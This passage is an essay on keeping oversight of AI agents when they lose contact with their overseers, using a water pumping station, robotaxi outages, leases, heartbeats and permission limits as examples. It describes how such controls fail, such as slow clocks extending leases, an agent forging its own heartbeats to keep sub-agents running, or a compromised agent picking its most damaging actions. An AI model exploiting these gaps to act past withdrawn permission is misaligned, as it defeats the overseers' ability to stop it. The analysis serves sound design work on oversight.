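Salas also tested delegated permission with three local gateways that could approve actions themselves. Under normal conditions they carried out 60 actions, none of them under outdated rules. In a stress test, a gateway relied only on its clock, which was off by more than the design allowed, and acted about 26 milliseconds before new rules were due to take effect. That error was small, but a station whose clock was an hour slow would keep using a permission for an hour after it expired.

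The most serious criticism of the theorem, made in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015), is that Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability sets no deadline for a response. If every partition eventually ends, a machine can wait until then, answer correctly and still count as available. Their first proof therefore works only if a partition can last forever. Kleppmann also notes that the definition requires only working machines to respond, so a system whose machines all shut themselves down counts as available. An agent that halted whenever it lost contact would also meet this definition.

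Kleppmann concludes that people should stop using CAP to reason about real systems. He suggests asking instead whether an operation has to wait for the network. An outage can slow only the operations that have to wait, and it can delay them until it ends.

For the pumping station, this criticism makes the argument more precise without overturning it. The agent has to give up either oversight or action only if the outage lasts longer than the action can wait. Suppose the pumps at station 3 are off and the agent needs approval to restart them. The station's half-full tank can supply the town for three hours. If the line is back in 20 minutes, the agent can wait for approval and the town keeps its water. If the repair takes four hours, the town will have no water for the last hour unless the agent restarts the pumps without approval.

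Some failures that look like partitions don't require a system to give up either oversight or action. An article in Communications of the ACM warns against giving up consistency too quickly, and argues that the real solution to heavy load is more capacity. If station 3 gets no answer because the checker has too many requests, a second server could restore both oversight and action.

### What oversight costs while the link works

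Checking takes time even when nothing has failed. In 2012 the computer scientist Daniel Abadi extended CAP to cover this cost, under the name PACELC: if there is a Partition, choose between Availability and Consistency; Else, choose between Latency (delay) and Consistency. Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, gave it a formal proof. Let r be the time a read takes, w the time a write takes, and d the shortest time in which a message can travel between the machines. If the read and the write overlap, a consistent system must satisfy

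r + w ≥ d

If the two operations together took less time than d, no message sent during one could arrive before the other ended, so neither machine's behaviour could depend on what the other was doing. The same difficulty arises in the proof of CAP.

In oversight, the write is the overseer withdrawing permission, and the read is the agent checking for permission before it acts. Suppose a message between the station and the centre takes a tenth of a second. The agent can check its own copy of the permission instantly if each withdrawal takes a tenth of a second to complete, or withdrawals can be instant if the agent waits a tenth of a second at each check. Golab notes that practical systems wait for acknowledgements, which at least doubles the minimum delay. At a fifth of a second per check, a coding agent that made 5,000 checked calls in a day would spend about 17 minutes waiting, and a human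 reviewer would add far more.

In a partition, the extreme case, the delay d grows to the length of the outage, so either the agent must wait that long to act or the withdrawal takes that long to take effect. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) relates three quantities: how out of date the information is, how slow the response is, and how long communication takes. If communication time grows without limit, so must at least one of the other two, and CAP follows as a special case.

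### A rule for choosing

The theorem doesn't determine which of the two to give up. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) gives two driving examples in which safety requires opposite choices. Autonomous cars that negotiate over a network for the use of a junction should stay out of it until they agree, because cars with different information may crash. A car with both a brake pedal and a camera-based braking system should brake as soon as the driver presses the pedal, even if the camera system has not yet reported.

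Salas chooses oversight for banks and other large institutions, arguing that letting agents act on stored permission "trades a visible outage for silent institutional divergence". This is persuasive where staff know how to handle an outage and can correct the backlog later, but less so for a pump, where the outage itself may be the harm.

A simple way to choose is to compare the expected cost of each mistake. Let q be the chance that the overseer would have refused the action, H the harm from running an action that deserved refusal, and V the loss from holding back a good one. Running the action unreviewed has an expected cost of qH. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − q)V. The agent should therefore run the action if

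qH < (1 − q)V

Suppose the agent at station 3 wants to place a routine chlorine order. Flushing a bad delivery out of the pipes would cost the town $50,000, a late order would incur a $100 surcharge, and the centre refuses one such order in a thousand. The expected cost is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50 for placing the order and 0.999 × $100 = $99.90 for holding it, so the agent should place it.

The decision depends heavily on the inputs. The two costs are equal when q is V/(V + H), which is just under 0.2% here, so doubling q reverses the decision. The next table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

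| Figures | Expected cost of running | Expected cost of holding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.001, H = $50,000, V = $100 | $50 | $99.90 | Run |
| q raised to 0.002 | $100 | $99.80 | Hold |
| q raised to 0.03 | $1,500 | $97 | Hold |
| H raised to $5 million | $5,000 | $99.90 | Hold |
| V lowered to $20 | $50 | $19.98 | Hold |

The 3% row uses the rate at which Claude Code's users reject permission requests. At that rate, with V at $100, the agent should act alone only if the possible harm is below about $3,200.

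The same figures give a value for the connection. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action to a human who may switch it off. They calculate how much the robot gains by proposing the action rather than taking the better of its other two options. If an action can only be good or bad, and the human always judges correctly, their formula reduces to the smaller of qH and (1 − q)V. That is $50 for the chlorine order, so a backup line would be worth up to $50 for each such order it let the centre review.

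Asking a human is less useful if the human makes mistakes, and it can even do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that q is known, but small probabilities are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that q is below 0.2%, the centre would need about 1,500 similar requests in a row without a refusal. Its records may also understate the danger, because overseers approve some requests they should refuse. If the centre's staff caught only 13.6% of bad orders, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and never refused a good one, a refusal rate of 0.1% would mean that about 0.7% of orders were bad. The expected cost of running an order would then be about $370, and the agent should hold it.

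The estimate of q should come from the centre's records, not from the agent's confidence in its own plan. An agent certain that its orders were good would set q to zero, and the rule would then let it run anything, however large H was. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch model to humans with limited rationality, and proves that in that case a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

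Silence alone is no reason to change q. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human's decision to switch off a robot, which carries information about the action, from a random failure such as a lightning strike, which carries none. A broken line is usually a random failure, so the agent should not read it as either consent or refusal. The exceptions are a line that somebody cut on purpose and an outage that shares a cause with another problem, such as a flood that damages both the line and the water supply.

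The longer the outage lasts, the higher q becomes, because the centre has had more time to withdraw its permission. Suppose it withdraws permissions of this kind about once every 1,000 hours. After an hour without contact, q is about 0.001 and the agent may still order. After two hours, q reaches the threshold and the agent should stop. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* sets a cruder limit by denying every action after the same time out of contact, even though some actions are more dangerous than others and some do more harm if delayed.

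The harm, H, must also be finite, because an infinite H would make the rule forbid any action with even a tiny chance of refusal. The rule also compares only expected costs, so it can favour an action that risks disaster. Suppose the stations place 100 such orders during a long outage, all with the supplier whose chlorine may be contaminated. The expected costs are $5,000 for running the orders and $9,990 for holding them, so the rule favours running them. But if one bad batch spoils every delivery, the town has a one in a thousand chance of losing $5 million. A town that could not survive that loss should set a stricter limit than the rule does.

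Finally, the rule gives V a single value, but the loss from holding an action depends on how long the outage lasts. If the line is back in 20 minutes, there may be no loss from holding the chlorine order. If the outage lasts past the supplier's deadline, holding the order costs the $100 surcharge. If the station then runs out of chlorine overnight, the town must choose between untreated water and no water, and V could exceed H.

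## When stopping is not safe

Many designs stop an AI system when it loses contact with its overseer. This works only if stopping puts the system in a safe state that it can reach from its current condition and maintain without help, at an acceptable risk, for a stated time.

Station 3 can always stop its pumps, because its own controllers can switch them off. It can stay stopped until the tank runs out, which takes six hours from full. Suppose only a technician can restart the pumps, and the technician needs an hour to get there. The centre must then send someone within five hours of the stop if the tank was full, two hours if it was half full, and half an hour if it was a quarter full. With less than 500 cubic metres in the tank, stopping is not safe, because the water runs out before the technician arrives.

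The rule "on loss of contact, stop the pumps" is therefore incomplete. It also needs a tank level below which the pumps keep running and a time by which someone must be on the way. A real utility would also reserve some water for fighting fires, which shortens all these times.

### The mathematics of a safe state

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how control engineers treat this problem. It describes a vehicle by its state, such as its position and speed, and by its mode, meaning conditions such as whether the radio link works. A change of mode can alter how the vehicle moves, what it can sense or which states count as safe.

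Each mode has a safe set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. Inside it lies a smaller set that engineers call control-invariant. If f(x, u) is the state that follows when the system takes action u in state x, the condition for this smaller set, X, is

for every x in X, some available u keeps f(x, u) in X

A system that starts in X can stay safe indefinitely, as long as it keeps choosing the right actions.

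At the pumping station, x is the volume of water in the tank, and any volume above zero is in the safe set. While the agent can pump 500 cubic metres an hour, it can hold the tank at any level, so all those volumes are also control-invariant. Once the pumps are off and the agent cannot restart them, no volume is control-invariant, because the level falls whatever the agent does. The station then stays in the safe set only until the tank is empty.

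Zheng and colleagues also define an inevitable failure set, the states from which no action can prevent a failure. A stopped station with 400 cubic metres left and a technician an hour away is in this set. A fallback that begins after the system notices a fault is too late if the system is already in the set.

One remedy is to plan before anything has failed. Zheng and colleagues call a method reactive if it responds to a fault after the system detects it, and proactive if it prepares for several possible futures at once. A proactive planner can require each of those futures to end in a control-invariant state. At station 3, that could mean keeping the tank above half full whenever the line has been unreliable. For a car, it could mean staying off a long bridge with no hard shoulder unless it can cross without help.

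Zheng and colleagues also describe a fallback that doesn't require stopping, which Singletary and others (2022) developed for aircraft that lose the pilot's radio link. The onboard software keeps following the pilot's last known commands and changes them only as much as needed to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. As with all these methods, the guarantee is only as good as the model behind it, so if the engineers left icy roads out of the model, the proof doesn't cover them.

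### Braking when the remote driver disappears

In remote driving, a person controls a car from a distance through its cameras and a radio link. If the car has no driving software of its own, it cannot safely continue when the link fails. Many designs make it brake to a standstill at once. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated how this affects the driver behind.

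The simulation used about 186,000 starting scenes, taken from drone recordings of real traffic on a straight city street with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Each scene had one vehicle following another. The simulation cut the front vehicle's connection and made it brake. After a set reaction time, the driver behind braked at up to 3.41 metres per second squared, which is firm but well below what a car can do.

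Brettin and colleagues ran every scene with two models of that driver. One always brakes at the full 3.41, while the other adjusts its braking to the gap and the speeds. The ranges in the table cover both models.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
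| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages are shares of starting scenes, and real crash rates would be far lower. Many scenes are successive frames of the same two vehicles, and the simulation doesn't account for how often a link fails or how often another vehicle is close behind when it does. The bottom rows use reaction times that road-safety guidance adopts to cover nearly all drivers, so many drivers would react faster. The two models also disagree widely in those rows, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The study does show that a sudden stop can cause a crash in ordinary city traffic. Even when both drivers braked harder, at 6.5 metres per second squared, with a one-second reaction time, about 10% of scenes ended in a collision.

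Braking gently protects the driver behind but endangers anyone in front, because the car travels further with nobody steering. From 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 3.41 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres and four seconds. At half that rate, it needs about 56 metres and eight seconds.

Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to keep remotely driven cars from hitting obstacles ahead. The remote driver sees the path the car would follow if the link failed, and must drive so that this path is always clear. Brettin and colleagues doubt that this is always possible. A long corridor is hard to keep clear on a street full of parked cars, and a short one forces the car to brake hard. The corridor also doesn't help if a pedestrian steps into it from behind a van.

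German rules for remote driving require a minimal risk manoeuvre that is distinct from automatic emergency braking. According to Brettin and colleagues, the rules do not specify what the manoeuvre must be able to do.

Unlike these cars, a robotaxi carries its own driving software and sensors, so it can still steer to the kerb after losing contact with its operators. That makes stopping in a traffic lane harder to justify.

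### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had its largest driverless operation in China in Wuhan. At 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, Wuhan police began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

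TechNode reported that some cars were stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and that other vehicles hit several of them from behind. Police and company staff went from car to car to get people out, and finished in the early hours of 1 April. Police reported no injuries. Some passengers had waited nearly two hours. They could open the doors, but many did not want to get out on a busy road.

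Passengers got very different amounts of help:

- One car's screen announced a fault in the driving system, told the passenger to stay belted in and promised staff in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed the SOS button and soon reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. This account appears in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).
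- Lu Guanggu was stuck on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and customer service did not answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue", while the app still showed the trip as active. His usual 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, as Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports. The company offered him free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.
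- Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, and the system hung up each time. It took more than 20 calls to the hotline to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The police made a preliminary judgement that a "system failure" was the cause, but did not say which system had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at the same time, they had more likely lost communication with the company's backend than suffered a fault in their driving software. That inference is reasonable, but a fault in anything else the cars share could produce the same pattern. FintecDaily reports that a map fault had already made Apollo Go suspend service in August 2024.

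One passenger's emergency call from inside the car got through in well under a minute, and Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. At least some cars could therefore still exchange signals with the company. Unless the SOS system used a separate network, the mobile network was working in those places, and any break in communication was probably closer to Baidu's servers.

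In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped under their "minimal risk strategy". The city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation, but in late July The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or what it had changed.

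According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to new cities. The regulators gave no public explanation. Three national agencies also told cities to review the safety of their programmes. Regulators gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June. By August, people could again book Apollo Go cars in three of Wuhan's outer districts. That month, the company changed its user agreement to list network faults and interrupted communication among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

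### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months before the Wuhan outage, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 robotaxis in the city stopped at junctions or in the middle of them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that some of the cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the robotaxis off the road.

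Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm its choice before it crosses. In a statement three days later, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also said that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog, and that slow responses had added to the congestion. The figure suggests that the cars could usually cope with the junctions, but it does not show how many crossings needed confirmation or how long the cars waited for it.

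According to Waymo, the requests did arrive, so this was an overload rather than a lost connection. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, also thought too many cars needed help at once. He called it an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

The mobile network may also have played a part. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks, but not which ones or for how long. Experts told Axios they suspected cars had lost contact with the remote centre, but they said this before Waymo's statement. A backlog of requests means many cars still had a working connection. Others may have had none, and people on the street could not have told which cars were still connected.

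A second mobile network would help a car that had lost its connection, and more remote staff would shorten the queue for cars awaiting confirmation, but neither would solve the other problem. A car could cope with both problems if it could safely cross a junction without confirmation when the traffic lights are out.

### The minimal risk condition and its missing floor

Engineers of automated vehicles call a safe state the "minimal risk condition." SAE J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. Under the standard's levels of driving automation, a Level 3 system can hand control back to a person when it meets trouble, but a Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

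In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that this definition needs a floor, meaning a level of risk that the stopped car may not exceed, whatever its alternatives. The definition needs one because "minimal" is relative. If a car can only stop in a fast lane or keep driving blind, stopping is less risky, so a designer could call that stop the minimal risk condition even though the car might be hit at any moment.

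Smith applies this to a car waiting for remote assistance. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs at Level 4. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3. That would matter commercially because a Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over, and a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat.

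Some failures leave no good place to stop. A car that loses its steering on a bridge cannot reach the kerb, however strictly a safe stop is defined. A minimum standard can still help in such cases if regulators apply it before the car goes out and keep the system off roads where a foreseeable failure would leave it unable to meet the standard. Lost contact is one of the most foreseeable failures, and a car that loses contact can still steer. Zhu made a similar point about Wuhan when he said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

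China's new rules partly set a minimum requirement. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the Internet Info Agency's (2026) summary of the June draft, a Level 4 system must manage risks itself, without relying on remote assistance to drive. Models already approved have until August 2028 to comply. 凤凰网科技 adds that when communication is unstable or remote help fails, the car's own system must carry out a "reasonable" control strategy. It is arguable whether stopping in a traffic lane would count as reasonable.

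Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles have required companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. The limit is sensible for one car, but a company with 100 stopped cars would need dozens of crews on call, and they would all have to drive through the traffic jams the cars had caused.

### One stopped car and a hundred

A single stopped car is often tolerable because other drivers can go around it and a crew can soon collect it. When a whole fleet stops, drivers may not be able to get around the cars, and crews may not be able to collect them quickly.

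Suppose a city has 1,000 two-lane stretches of road, and each stopped car blocks one lane at random. Two cars close a stretch if they stop in different lanes of it, so any pair has a 1 in 2,000 chance of closing one. Ten stopped cars make 45 pairs and close about 0.02 stretches on average. A hundred make 4,950 pairs and close about 2.5. Ten times as many cars therefore cause about 110 times as many closures. Real robotaxis cluster on busy streets, which makes closures even more likely.

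Analysing each car separately can hide this. Suppose each of 100 cars is stopped for one hour in every 1,000. If the faults are independent, any given pair of cars is stopped together for only one hour in a million. If all the faults come from one server, every car stops in the same hour, so the pair is stopped together for one hour in 1,000. Each car's record is the same in both cases, but the shared server causes 1,000 times as many road closures.

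The pumping stations have the same weakness. A full tank lasts six hours, and the town's only technician needs two hours to reach a station and restart its pumps, so nobody runs out of water if one station stops with a full tank. But if the approval service fails and all four stop together, the technician restarts the last one after eight hours, when its tank has been dry for two. The test for a safe state assumed, for each station, that the technician would be free.

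Cars can also trap each other. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the company may have needed to free them in a particular order. Doing so is difficult for a remote centre that handles each car's request separately. Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and streets blocked by the vehicles themselves.

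A designer can reduce the danger by making the fallback less uniform. Cars that lose contact could finish short trips, leave main roads before they stop, or choose different places to park. The stations could stop one at a time, starting with the fullest tank. Some machines would then run unsupervised for longer, so designers have to be confident in how those machines will behave.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

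Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, calls for high-risk systems to have, where appropriate and proportionate, a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. A button that only cuts power to the pumps filling a tank might satisfy the article when the tank is full and breach it when the tank is nearly empty.

The stop-button provision covers a person halting a system, but not a system that has lost contact with that person. The article's first paragraph is more relevant because it requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. However, it does not specify whether a station running on preset rules during an outage is under effective oversight.

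Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would seem to include a broken network connection. Perez observes that a backup or fail-safe plan is optional. Even so, a maker whose system had no way to handle lost contact would struggle to show that the system was as resilient as possible.

Both articles were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU's Parliament and Council agreed in 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, so it could cover the town's agents. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. Neither article applies directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves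 cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Future versions of those rules need only take the Act's requirements into account.

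## Heartbeats, time limits and leases for detecting lost contact

Whatever fallback a designer chooses, something has to start it. At station 3, that is silence lasting longer than a set limit.

### Why silence never proves a failure

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied networks with no limit on how long a message takes to arrive or a computer takes to perform its next step. In such a network, nobody can tell a crashed computer from one that is only "very slow" until the slow one answers. This is essentially why no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement among such computers if even one of them may crash, a result researchers had proved in 1985.

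Chandra and Toueg's answer was to accept a failure detector that makes mistakes and to describe how good it is by two properties. Completeness means that it eventually suspects every computer that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects one that is working. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that suspects every computer is complete and one that suspects none is never wrong about a working one. They outline a practical detector that aims for both:

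1. Every computer regularly sends the others a heartbeat.
2. If no heartbeat arrives from a computer within a time limit, the detector adds that computer to a list of suspects.
3. If a heartbeat arrives from it later, the detector takes it off the list and lengthens its time limit.

"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) proves that computers can reach agreement even if the failure detector goes on making mistakes forever. Most of the computers must keep working, and from some point on, at least one working computer must never be suspected of having failed. If the detector does worse than that, the computers may never decide, but they never reach conflicting decisions. A pumping station's designer could aim for the same property, so that a false alarm only delays an order.

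The third step is riskier for oversight, because each false alarm increases how long a real loss of contact can go unnoticed. If the limit began at 15 seconds and doubled with every false alarm, it would pass two hours after nine of them. An adjustable limit therefore needs a ceiling, which the town should base on how long it is willing to leave the agent unsupervised.

One-way heartbeats can also mislead, as with the server described earlier that could send but not receive. A numbered message that the centre must return is better, because the reply shows that both directions worked a moment ago. But the reply shows only that the program that sent it is running. If that is a separate communications program, the approval service behind it may have crashed hours earlier.

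A heartbeat can also carry information about a machine's security. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers in which each machine's heartbeat includes a sequence number, the time and the state of its security hardware, all signed by that hardware. If the state is clean, a coordinator requests renewal of the machine's permission; if not, the machine is removed.

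### False alarms against time unsupervised

Suppose each station sends a heartbeat every five seconds, the network loses 1% of them, and the centre raises an alarm after three misses in a row. If losses are independent, the average number of heartbeats before k misses in a row, with a loss rate p, is

(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ)

With a threshold of three misses, a station would raise a false alarm on average once every 1.01 million heartbeats or so, which is about 58 days. A company with 1,000 such stations would have about 17 false alarms a day. The next table shows the figures for other thresholds.

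| Misses before the alarm | Time to notice a real loss | False alarms at one station | False alarms at 1,000 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 seconds | Every 8 minutes | About 173,000 a day |
| 2 | 5–10 seconds | Every 14 hours | About 1,700 a day |
| 3 | 10–15 seconds | Every 58 days | About 17 a day |
| 4 | 15–20 seconds | Every 16 years | One every 6 days |

Waiting for a fourth missed heartbeat adds five seconds but cuts false alarms by less than the hundredfold in these figures, because real losses cluster. A congested link drops many messages together, and a router that restarts drops all of them for a minute.

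Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after one loss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of being lost too. Half of all losses begin a new run, and a quarter of those runs reach three. The system then raises one alarm in every 800 heartbeats, or one every 67 minutes instead of every 58 days. Waiting for a fourth miss only halves the number of alarms. In many of these cases the link really was down for 15 seconds, so the alarm is not quite false. The town then has to decide how long an interruption it can ignore, and the 1% figure doesn't help with that.

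Stations also tend to lose contact at the same time. If 1,000 stations use one network provider, a fault there sets off 1,000 alarms within seconds, and any agents that watch for the centre's heartbeats start their fallbacks together. The timing helps locate the fault. If the centre loses contact with all four of the town's stations in the same second, the most likely cause is the centre's own connection.

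### How a lease works

Chandra and Toueg explain that Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, forced a working computer to crash if the others wrongly suspected it had failed, making the suspicion true. A lease is permission that expires unless renewed, so it has a similar effect without anyone having to reach the suspected computer.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for workstations that share a file server. Each workstation keeps copies of files to save time, and the danger is that it goes on using a copy after somebody has changed the original. The protocol has four parts:

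1. **Grant.** When a workstation reads a file, the server sends a lease with it. Until the lease ends, the workstation may use its copy without asking.
2. **Renewal.** The workstation extends the lease by contacting the server again.
3. **Change.** If another workstation wants to change the file, the server must first get the leaseholder's consent or wait for the lease to end.
4. **Expiry.** When the lease runs out by the workstation's own clock, it stops using the copy. No message is needed.

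Gray and Cheriton found that short leases of around ten seconds performed well. A crash or lost message could slow the system but couldn't make it give wrong answers.

For an AI agent, the lease covers a permission instead of a file, and withdrawing the permission corresponds to changing the file. Suppose the centre grants station 3 a 60-second lease to place orders, and the station tries to renew it every 15 seconds, so that three attempts in a row must fail before it lapses. If the line breaks, the centre at least knows that the agent's permission to order will have expired once enough time has passed. The program that holds the supplier's password has to enforce the expiry.

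The method depends on the clocks at the station and the centre, which *Leases* assumes differ only slightly. A fast clock at the station is harmless, because the agent stops early and asks for another lease. If the station's clock is slow, or the centre's is fast, the agent keeps acting after the lease has ended by the centre's clock.

A delayed reply can also make a lease run too long if the station starts counting when the reply arrives. Suppose the station requests a renewal at 2:00:00, the centre grants 60 seconds at 2:00:01, and the reply sits in a queue until 2:00:31. The station's lease would then end 30 seconds later than the centre expects. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* avoids this by counting from when the machine sent its heartbeat and subtracting a safety margin. It also uses a clock that only counts forward, so correcting the time of day can't extend a lease.

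### The longest time an agent can act after withdrawal

The worst case begins when the centre renews the lease, withdraws permission a moment later and finds that the line has just failed. The agent then has the whole lease left. If its clock runs slow, the lease lasts slightly longer than it should. Just before the end, the agent may start an action that takes time to finish. With a lease of length L, a clock drift of ρ and a longest action of length A, the agent can go on acting for up to

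T = L + ρL + A

For a 60-second lease, a drift of 100 parts per million and a 20-second action, this is 60 + 0.006 + 20, or about 80 seconds. Drift hardly matters here, but it matters far more if the lease ends at a stated time of day, because the error then builds up from when the clock was last set. A clock that runs slow by 100 parts per million loses 8.6 seconds a day, so after a month without correction the station would keep each permission more than four minutes too long.

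The action is the easiest term to remove from T, which falls to about 60 seconds if the agent starts only actions it can finish before the lease ends. While the line works, the station always has about 45 seconds left on its lease, so this rule would rarely delay a 20-second action. It would prevent a two-hour dosing programme unless the agent could break it into short steps.

The formula also assumes that an action ends when the software reports that it has ended. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, using small scripted workflows with no language model. None of the frameworks reliably prevented further effects after a run had been paused, cancelled or timed out. In some, a tool finished its work after the framework had reported a timeout. One made the caller wait past the deadline while the action completed, and another did not allow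 a timeout on any tool that it couldn't interrupt.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, which must approve every action before it takes effect and refuses any from a cancelled run. In the tests it blocked every violation and added about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if no action can bypass it. Without a similar check, the station's 20-second figure is a guess.

It makes more sense to choose the lease's length by how much damage the agent could do before it expires than by how long partitions last. Repairs to a partition often take tens of minutes or hours, and a lease that outlasted most of them would leave the agent unsupervised for just as long. Choosing the length this way means accepting that the lease will expire during a serious outage.

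### Counting actions instead of seconds

The damage an agent can do before its lease expires depends on how fast it acts. In 60 seconds, an agent that adjusts a pump once a minute acts about once, while one that calls other programs can act thousands of times. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates the maximum number of unauthorised actions under a lease as the agent's speed multiplied by the lease length, and proposes permissions that expire after a fixed number of actions.

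In one simulation, a sales agent made 100 calls per time step and lost its permission at the start of a 60-step lease. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls before the lease ended. It made 500 when the authority sent a withdrawal message that took five steps to arrive, and 50 when its permission was limited to 50 calls. This case had no randomness, so the results only confirm the multiplication. However, the 50-call limit holds even if an outage prevents the withdrawal message from arriving.

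In Parakhin's banking scenario, the count limit lost its advantage over the lease. Ten slower agents made an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls with a count limit of 60 and 29.9 with a lease. The agents acted only about once every two steps, so they used up their counts slowly. The lease also had only 20 of its 120 steps left at withdrawal, so it performed better than it would on average.

A slow agent can keep a count-limited permission for a long time: at one order a day, 50 orders last 50 days. The obvious fix is to end the permission after 60 seconds or 50 actions, whichever comes first, but neither limit takes account of what the actions are. Parakhin concedes that a compromised agent could choose the 50 most damaging actions. At the pumping station, one false boil-water notice could do more harm than 50 changes to pump speed.

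### Heartbeats that sub-agents must show

Sub-agents may run on other machines with credentials of their own, so stopping their parent, the agent that started them, doesn't stop them. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes to tie each sub-agent's credentials to regular signs of life from its parent:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period.
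2. The sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat to each request it makes and signs the request with its own key.
3. The service that receives the request checks both signatures and, by its own clock, the age of the heartbeat. It refuses anything more than three periods old.

The operator withdraws permission by stopping the parent, which also stops the heartbeats. The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock, so a chemical supplier could refuse station 3's sub-agents even if neither the supplier nor the station could reach the centre. This works only if the heartbeats originate at the centre. If the station's own agent generates them, it can keep its sub-agents running throughout an outage.

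After the operator stops the parent, a sub-agent can keep getting requests accepted for at most the permitted age of a heartbeat, plus one heartbeat interval, plus any clock error. With perfect clocks that is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2. Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over access tokens that last an hour, but the improvement over five-minute certificates, which the paper also considers, is about sevenfold. Clock error reduces the improvement further, since a service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted requests for 70 seconds. None of these times include how long it takes somebody to notice that the parent has gone wrong.

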